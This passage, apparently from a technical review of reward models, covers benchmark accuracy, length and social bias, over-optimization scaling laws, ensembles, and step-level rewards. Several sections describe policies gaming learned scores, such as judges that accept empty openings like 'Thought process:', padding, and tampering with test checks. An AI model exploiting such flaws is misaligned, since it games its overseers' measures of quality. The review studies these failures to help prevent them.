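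| Answer | Policy's probability | True reward | Flat model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B (padded, correct) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| C (confident, wrong) | 0.3 | -1 | 0.00 | -1 |

The policy's true average reward is 0.6 before training. Training it on each model gives the following results:

| | Flat model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
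| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.035 | 1.3 |
| True average after one step of size 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| True average of the best policy at $\beta = 1$ | 0.64 | 1.07 |

The spread model is less accurate, but it trains the policy better here because it quickly moves probability away from the wrong answer. The flat model would be better for best-of-N, since it always ranks the best available answer first. It would also lead to a better policy eventually if training had no KL penalty or time limit, because the policy would end up always writing A rather than B, as it would with the spread model.

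Multiplying the flat model's scores by 20 would fix this example, but a single multiplier won't work if the scores are flat on some prompts and spread out on others. It also amplifies any errors along with the useful differences.

The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores answers A, B and C at 0.10, 0.05 and -3. Its scores vary widely for a policy that often writes C and hardly at all for one that never does. Developers therefore can't measure this spread with a fixed set of benchmark answers and have to use the policy's own. Low variance might also explain some of the failures when the reward model and the policy have different origins.

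### Length, style and the base model

Frick and colleagues report results for a "NaiveVerbosityModel", which presumably just picks the longer answer. It chose the correct answer 46% of the time overall and only 31% in coding. A reward model that scores longer answers higher would lose accuracy on those questions.

The same bias probably helps on other benchmarks. In LegalRewardBench, the good answers are about a third longer than the bad ones on average. In Long-form RewardBench, the good answers average 3,208 tokens and the bad ones 2,741. Huang, He and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily indicate a bias, because a longer text often contains more useful information. Even if they are right, a reward model could still get some of its score by favoring longer answers. In many RubricBench pairs the worse answer is longer, so a model's rank can depend on whether a benchmark's better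 answers tend to be longer.

Older models had a similar problem with style. *Think Twice* lists five scalar models that scored 88 to 94 on RewardBench but 67 to 70 on RM-Bench, where the response with the better style can have the worse content. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer scalar model, scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, so this weakness has shrunk.

A reward model also inherits strengths and weaknesses from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different language models on the same data. In mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Preference data mattered more in other categories, where one dataset improved Focus and Safety and another improved Factuality.

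### Social bias

Values may carry over from the base model too. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared RewardBench scores with measures of social bias in 24 models. One test, StereoSet, gives a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the second in 49% of pairs, which looks almost perfectly neutral. The breakdown is very different:

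| Type of stereotype | Pairs in which the model prefers the anti-stereotype | Correlation with RewardBench score (13 reward models) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 60% | 0.70 |
| Race | 57% | 0.73 |
| Profession | 42% | 0.51 |
| Gender | 36% | 0.18 |

Preferences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The correlations in the last column exclude DPO-trained policies, and only the correlations for religion and race are statistically significant. Reward models with higher benchmark scores were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but not reliably more likely to avoid the other two kinds. Across all 24 models, the correlation for gender was -0.37, which could be due to chance.

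Even the favorable results on race and religion may have little to do with the benchmark. Across the 24 models, the association disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same base-model family. A reward model's family predicted its stereotypes better than its benchmark score did. The cause could be the base model itself or the preference data that developers tend to use with it.

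Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at picking the better response. Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired stereotypical continuations that fit the context with unrelated sentences. Four of the five models they studied closely preferred the relevant sentence in 87 to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypes, preferred the unrelated sentence in 56%. Adding an instruction to continue the text reduced that to about 13%, so part of the problem was the prompt format.

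Format had an even larger effect on a test of moral judgment. INF-ORM-70B, which scored 95.0 on RewardBench, ranked 39% of short everyday moral cases correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. With an instruction that made the task clear, it ranked 99.6% correctly. A low benchmark score can therefore mean that the reward model lacks a value or that the prompt didn't make the task clear.

Different tests of one bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in WinoGender, a test that changes only the pronoun in a sentence about an occupation. But on StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train policies on these models, so it's unknown how much of either bias would appear in a policy's answers.

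### When the right answer depends on the request

In most benchmarks, one answer counts as better for everybody. *RMGAP* starts with four acceptable answers in different styles and writes a separate prompt for each, so that a different answer is right each time. For example, answer A is the best choice for someone who wants a line about Martian sunsets for a quiz card, but B may be better for someone who wants a relaxed paragraph to read aloud to a class. A reward model that always prefers A or always prefers B will fail on one of these prompts.

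The most accurate of 24 model configurations chose the right answer 49.27% of the time, where chance is 25%. It used Qwen3-235B, a large language model prompted to rank all four answers. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 49.16% with a small fraction of the parameters. When the same request was worded three different ways, the scalar model kept the same ranking 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

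The method of extracting a score also made a large difference. The table shows pairwise accuracy for four methods applied to one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of a chosen verdict token | 66.8% |
| Endogenous reward | 61.3% |
| Ranking all four answers in words | 58.2% |
| Rating each answer separately in words | 43.8% |

The last figure is below chance, probably because separate ratings often tie and the benchmark counts ties as errors. The endogenous reward, which needs no preference training, scored higher than both DPO-trained models but lower than every scalar model in the main results.

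These scores may understate how useful reward models are in practice. Language models wrote the answers and the tailored prompts, and the answers to a mathematics problem differ only in style. Choosing between two correct proofs by their formality is hard, and choosing wrongly is less harmful than choosing a false proof. *RMGAP* also has no downstream test, so nobody knows whether a reward model with a better score would train a more adaptable policy.

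### Long answers

Long-form RewardBench covers question answering, writing, chat, mathematics and answers based on retrieved documents. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 3 billion parameters had the best overall score, 74.9, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6. The two models differed much more on individual tasks. The Skywork model scored 87.5% on question answering, where no model outside its series exceeded 62%, but its 57.3% on answers based on retrieved documents was the lowest in the main table.

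Judge models did best in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and most scalar models about 70%. But Gemini's overall score fell from 73.6 to 40.8 when it rated each answer separately instead of seeing the answers side by side. Huang, He and colleagues attribute such drops to ties, which their benchmark also counts as errors. The drop matters for training, which often needs a separate numerical reward for each answer.

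They also inserted factual errors and harmful statements at different places in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as the answers got longer, and it was worst at finding those in the middle. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error came near the end. A benchmark with short answers can't detect either weakness. This could also affect training, since a policy might learn to avoid mistakes only in the parts of an answer where the reward model detects them.

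### Testing for the intended use

For best-of-N, a benchmark should use answers from the language model the developer plans to deploy, with as many candidates per prompt as the deployed system will have. PPE comes closest, with 32 answers per question. The prompts should cover the range of requests and answer lengths the system will face, with requests worded in several ways.

A benchmark for reward models used in training must also measure the spread of scores across the policy's own answers to each prompt. It also needs to compare the score gaps between good and bad answers with the gaps between equally good ones, as in Ties. Because the reward model's lineage matters so much, the results should apply to a particular pair of reward model and policy, not to the reward model alone.

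*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which concentrate on a reward model's failures, predict later performance better than average scores do, so a benchmark's headline figure should probably not be an average. Suppose one reward model scores 80% in each of ten categories, while another scores 90% in nine and 10% in the last. The second has the higher average, 82%, but training with it could push a policy toward the mistakes it rewards in the tenth category.

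Researchers would still have to check any such benchmark against training results. A good test would be to take ten reward models with similar scores on existing benchmarks, publish the new benchmark's ranking of them, and then train several different policies with each, repeating the runs to measure noise. If the trained policies were equally good, as they nearly were for reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, the benchmark should have ranked the reward models as tied.

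## What happens when a model is optimized against a learned score

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers it didn't select, but in best-of-N sampling and in training, the reward model's own scores determine which answers are favored. An overrated answer is therefore more likely to be favored than an equally good one with an accurate score. With enough optimization, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

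### How selection picks out errors

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50, but half of that is error, so its true quality averages 1.25. Selecting on true quality would have given an average of 1.77.

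*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that expected quality rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, which here is one half. Noise of this kind makes selection less efficient, but choosing from more answers still raises expected quality.

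For quality to fall, bad answers have to be especially common among the very highest scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that always gets the top score but has a true quality of -3:

| N | True quality, noise only | Chance that a trick answer wins | True quality, noise and trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | -1.05 |

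A developer who tried best-of-16 would hardly notice the trick, and one who watched only the score would see it keep improving up to N = 1,000.

### The KL cost of best-of-N

The answers that best-of-N returns follow a different distribution from single samples. The KL divergence between the two measures how hard the selection is.

Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-N. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, this gives

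$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The result is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats.

The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, so it is exact only if no two answers tie and no single answer has a probability above zero. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a real language model the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For the three Mars answers, best-of-16 picks A about 97% of the time, and the true divergence is 1.46 nats. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N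 tries, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word ones.

### The "gold" reward model experiment

Measuring true quality at every stage of optimization would require a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They scored pairs of answers with this "gold" model and, in every pair, labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

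With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. The team described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with two fitted coefficients for each method:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
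| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

In each curve, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors reduce it. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples, and the gain falls to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. The RL curve probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

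As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the team could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same data didn't improve it.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimize sooner. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, which makes KL divergence a poor way to compare how hard two different methods optimize.

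The experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the people whose choices it was trained on. If those people overrated long answers, the gold model probably does too, and padding would appear as an improvement in the curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between labels and what people want. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

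### What later work confirmed and revised

The models in that experiment belong to the GPT-3 generation, but the same rise and fall has appeared in newer ones. It also appears in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. As the policies moved further from the reference, the share of their summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human ones rose and then fell.

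With a weak penalty for diverging from the reference model, the policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the training method least prone to deterioration. Correcting for length changed the performance curve but didn't remove the decline. The accuracy of a policy's implicit reward on comparisons was barely related to the quality of its summaries, so a developer couldn't use it to decide when to stop training.

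Gao's RL curve fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm the hump but don't show which formula is right. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to a loss that leaves too much undetermined, so DPO can move probability to answers nobody compared.

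Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt, the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

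The first limit applies because the KL budget restricts how hard a policy can select, and the second because the policy can't select on information missing from the comparisons. Additional data quickly becomes less valuable. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the second limit by only 11%. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so the same increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

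The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two larger proxies, trained on clean labels, more clearly favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$.

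The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models, however, generalize between similar answers. The experiment also increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from covering more subjects. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

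### Small errors and heavy tails

A reward model can have a very small average error and still lead to a very bad policy. In the Mars example, a fourth answer could be the word "blue" repeated 500 times, which the reference policy writes once in 10,000 samples. Its true reward is -3, but the reward model gives it 12. If the reward model scores the other three answers correctly, its average error is 0.0015, and only about one random pair in 5,000 contains the bad answer.

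With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy gives the bad answer a weight of $0.0001 \times e^{12}$, or about 16, while the other three answers together get 2.95. The trained policy therefore writes "blue" 500 times in 85% of its answers, and the average true reward falls from 0.6 to -2.3. The policy's regret, which is its shortfall from the best achievable policy, is large even though the reward model's error is tiny. Raising $\beta$ to 3 cuts the bad answer's share to 0.4% and brings the average true reward to 0.95. The penalty limits the effect of this error only if the developer sets it high enough, and the error is too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

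Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar accuracy can make very different choices when used to select outputs. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On unseen comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models pretrained with different seeds chose different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them made their rankings diverge further.

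Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases a KL penalty can't guarantee any improvement. They write the score as true quality plus an error and consider how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

If a learned score's error on the reference policy's answers exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a policy could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise write answers with errors above 1,000. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.08 nats. If it wrote answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score would still rise by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Almost all its answers would still be the reference policy's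 own, so true quality would hardly improve. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, writing answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and they can't exist if the reward has an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise indefinitely if quality has no upper limit and quality and error are independent and light-tailed. But independence is doubtful. In the repeated "blue" example, large error comes with low quality, so the policy is ruined even though the score is bounded.

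Kwa and colleagues examined which case applies in practice, using two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, although one result on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. This suggests that heavy tails weren't the main problem for those models, but it doesn't rule them out for newer reward models.

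### Testing the remedies

The KL penalty is the standard remedy. Gao and colleagues left it out of their main PPO experiments, and when they added it, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping takes no extra computation, but the developer has to know where the gold score peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show this.

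Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, so the policy can still benefit from the fifth model's mistake. Taking the lowest score gives 1. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 0.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining scores from five 44-million-parameter reward models, using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a variance penalty. A 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. In best-of-N sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the team deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty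 prevented any visible decline in the gold score up to N = 12,500, but the mean still over-optimized when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited performance. This is good evidence that ensembles let a policy move further from its starting point before its quality declines.

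But an ensemble only helps if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues' reward models all learned from the gold model's labels, so any preference of the gold model counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found several faults that every member shared. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and policies trained for summary quality became too wordy. Reward models with separate pretraining made a better ensemble than ones that differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining a language model five times takes a lot of computation. Even five fine-tuned copies need more memory and computation than one model, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Strengthening one reward model avoids running several, but *UMM-RM* (2025) notes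 that a single model can still inherit systematic biases.

The unknown constant in each prompt's scores also causes a problem for ensembles that use the lowest score. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, and the other members have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a loss term that pulls the scores of each pair toward zero.

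Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and refit the reward model. PARED's discriminators needed this refitting to keep answers from growing longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from their RL curve that if $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$ over a single round. The second round would add $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$.

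Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and simulated labels. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the safest choice, although it discarded what the policy had learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early over-optimization.

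### Do verifiers, rubrics and judges escape?

DeepSeek chose verifiers for mathematics and code so that policies would have no learned reward to exploit. A policy can't use confident prose to raise its score when a program only compares its numerical answer with the correct one. Such a program can still be incomplete or open to tampering, as Damani and colleagues' test-file experiment showed. More optimization doesn't make a sound check less reliable, but it makes the policy more likely to exploit any flaw in the check.

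Replacing the program with a judge model lets the policy exploit the score again, even when the judge can see the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had to decide whether each answer agreed with a reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Thought process:" with no solution, but the judge kept marking them as correct.

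The team then gave ten empty responses of this kind to a range of judges. The table shows how often some of them accepted two of the responses on a test covering several subjects:

| Judge | "Thought process:" | ":" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained judge) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

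These rewards can't exceed 1, so they can't have the heavy tails that worried Kwa and colleagues. A policy that solves half the problems would earn about 0.5 on average from an accurate judge, but it would earn about 0.7 from Qwen2.5-72B, with much less effort, by writing only "Let's solve this problem step by step."

Prompting the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially.

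The most effective remedy was to retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data rejected nearly all the empty responses and still agreed closely with human verdicts on real answers. On another test, a 32-billion-parameter version accepted some empty responses up to 5% of the time. These tests used a fixed list of phrases, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones, so a low error rate on the list doesn't guarantee that the judge will stay reliable through a long training run.

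Rubrics make some tricks harder because an answer has to satisfy several criteria at once. An empty opening would fail a criterion such as "gives the color as blue" if the judge applied it properly. But judges sometimes misapply even a good rubric, as they did on RubricBench, and optimization would favor answers that benefit from such mistakes. A policy can also satisfy every criterion and still be bad in a way nobody thought to list. With a rubric, though, a developer can see which criteria a suspicious answer passed and add one that it fails. IR³ is an attempt to recover similar information from a learned reward.

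### What would settle the question

All the experiments above that plot quality against distance from the reference policy use a model as the final judge. A better test would train one current language model against several kinds of reward: a single reward model, an ensemble, a refitted reward model, a judge with a rubric, and a verifier where one exists. Each should have the same budget for labels and computation. The runs should continue well past the expected peak, because in a short run a remedy that only delays the decline looks the same as one that prevents it.

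At regular points during optimization, two groups of people would compare the policy's answers with the reference policy's, without knowing which was which. One group would work quickly, like the raters who supplied the training data, and the other would have time, expertise and search tools. If both groups saw quality fall at the same point, the reward model would have failed to learn its raters' preferences, and more data or an ensemble should help. If only the careful group saw a decline, the policy would be exploiting the raters' own mistakes, which an ensemble trained on their choices can't correct.

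The researchers should publish their predictions first. Aouad and colleagues' rule implies that ten times as many comparisons should justify about 2.3 more nats of movement, and Gao and colleagues' rule implies that each extra round of refitting should help less than the last. Judges also need a test in which one team trains policies to fool the judge and another repairs it, until new attacks stop working or the repairs cause the judge to start rejecting good answers.

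## Scoring each step or only the whole answer

Most of the scores described so far apply to finished answers. But a solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and one score at the end doesn't show which of them made the answer right or wrong. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Sun and van der Schaar list mathematical reasoning among the tasks with sparse rewards, alongside board games, where a player learns only at the end whether the moves were any good. Accurate scores for each step would help, but researchers disagree about how to get them and whether they are worth the effort.

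### One mistake, scored two ways

An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores each step. Take the question "A day on Mars lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. How many hours are there in three Martian days?" The right answer is 74, but this solution makes a mistake in step 2:

| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward: step judged alone | Process reward: correct so far |
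|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 24 × 60 = 1,440 minutes | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 1,440 + 40 = 1,490 minutes | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3. 3 × 1,490 = 4,470 minutes | – | 1 | 0 |
| 4. 4,470 ÷ 60 = 74.5 hours | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two process rewards disagree about steps 3 and 4, which are valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

Training on the outcome reward makes every step of this solution less likely, including the correct first one. With enough samples, the effect on the correct step evens out. Suppose half of the model's solutions contain the slip and always fail, while 80% of the others succeed. The average reward is then 0.4. Solutions with the slip score 0.4 below that average, and the others score 0.4 above it on average. Step 1 appears equally often in both groups, so the effects on it cancel, but those on step 2 do not. Training on outcome rewards can therefore identify the faulty step, but only by comparing many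 solutions.

An outcome reward model predicts whether a finished answer is right, and a process reward model scores each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the type of reward model from the type of labels used to train it, because a developer can train a process reward model without any step labels.

### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems, which gave them 9,856 step labels. They also measured how often a right answer rested on wrong reasoning. For example, one solution contained the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks for two days.

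| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then RL on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
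| SFT, then RL on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but the reasoning was much worse. When a reward model was used, step labels made little difference to the number of right answers or the quality of the reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough, because raters often disagreed about what counted as an error.

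The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check steps, although it was trained only on outcome labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a network to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this finding may not carry over to other subjects, since bad reasoning seldom leads to the right result in mathematics.

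The best-known evidence for step labels comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), who collected 800,000 step labels on harder problems. Their process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate solutions each, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

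These two reward models had very different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained every reward model on the same solutions and changed only the labels, using their large process reward model as the annotator. The models trained on step labels ranked solutions better at every dataset size. This is strong evidence that step labels improve ranking in mathematics, although no human supplied the labels. Lightman and colleagues think that Uesato and colleagues saw no such gap because they had too few step labels. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. When most solutions contain a mistake, a reward model learns very little from a label that marks one more as wrong. Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores in either experiment.

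Multiplying the probabilities lowers the scores of longer solutions, even when each step is just as likely to be correct. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a solution with five steps scores 0.90 and one with 20 steps scores 0.67. Some developers use the lowest step score instead, which doesn't fall just because a solution is longer.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step counts as good if any of these continuations reaches the known final answer, which is the only human input.

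These labels measure how easily the model can reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the model recovers from the slip in the Mars solution 20% of the time. With four continuations, the wrong step has a 59% chance of getting a good label, and with eight the chance is 83%. A correct step in a very hard problem can also get a bad label. If the model reaches the right answer from there only 5% of the time, the step has an 81% chance of getting a bad label with four continuations.

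Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that the labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations, which they attributed to false positives like the one above. Using the share of successful continuations as the label avoids this, but a reward model trained on those labels did no better.

They tested the step scores both for choosing among 256 solutions and for training with PPO. The baseline is a majority vote in the first three rows and the model before RL in the last two:

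| Use | Model and problems | Baseline | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | LLaMA2-70B, grade-school | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Choosing | LLaMA2-70B, competition | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| Choosing | DeepSeek-67B, competition | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| Training | Mistral-7B, grade-school | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Training | Mistral-7B, competition | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

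Step scores came out ahead in every row, but some of the leads are small. A lead of 1.7 points on the 500 competition problems used to test choosing between solutions is eight or nine problems. For Mistral's competition solutions, choosing by step score beat a majority vote before RL (37.3% to 35.1%) but lost to it after RL (41.1% to 42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues think this happened because the reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

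### Scoring progress

A step in a promising solution gets a high score from sampled continuations even if the step itself did nothing. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the score should instead be the change in the chance of success. With invented chances, the Mars solution looks like this:

| After | Chance of reaching 74 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.50 | – |
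| Step 1 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Step 2 (the slip) | 0.20 | -0.40 |
| Step 3 | 0.10 | -0.10 |
| Step 4 | 0.00 | -0.10 |

The difference matters in beam search, which keeps only the partial solutions with the best scores. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a good position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a worse one. A search that ranks only by the resulting chance of success keeps the first and discards the second. Their method adds a multiple of the progress to the chance of success, so a step that helps a lot can be kept.

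The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the policy itself does, rewarding progress adds nothing to RL, because an ordinary outcome reward already credits each step with its progress on average. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different model, which they call the prover. A very strong prover succeeds after any step and a very weak one always fails, so neither one's success rate shows which steps are good.

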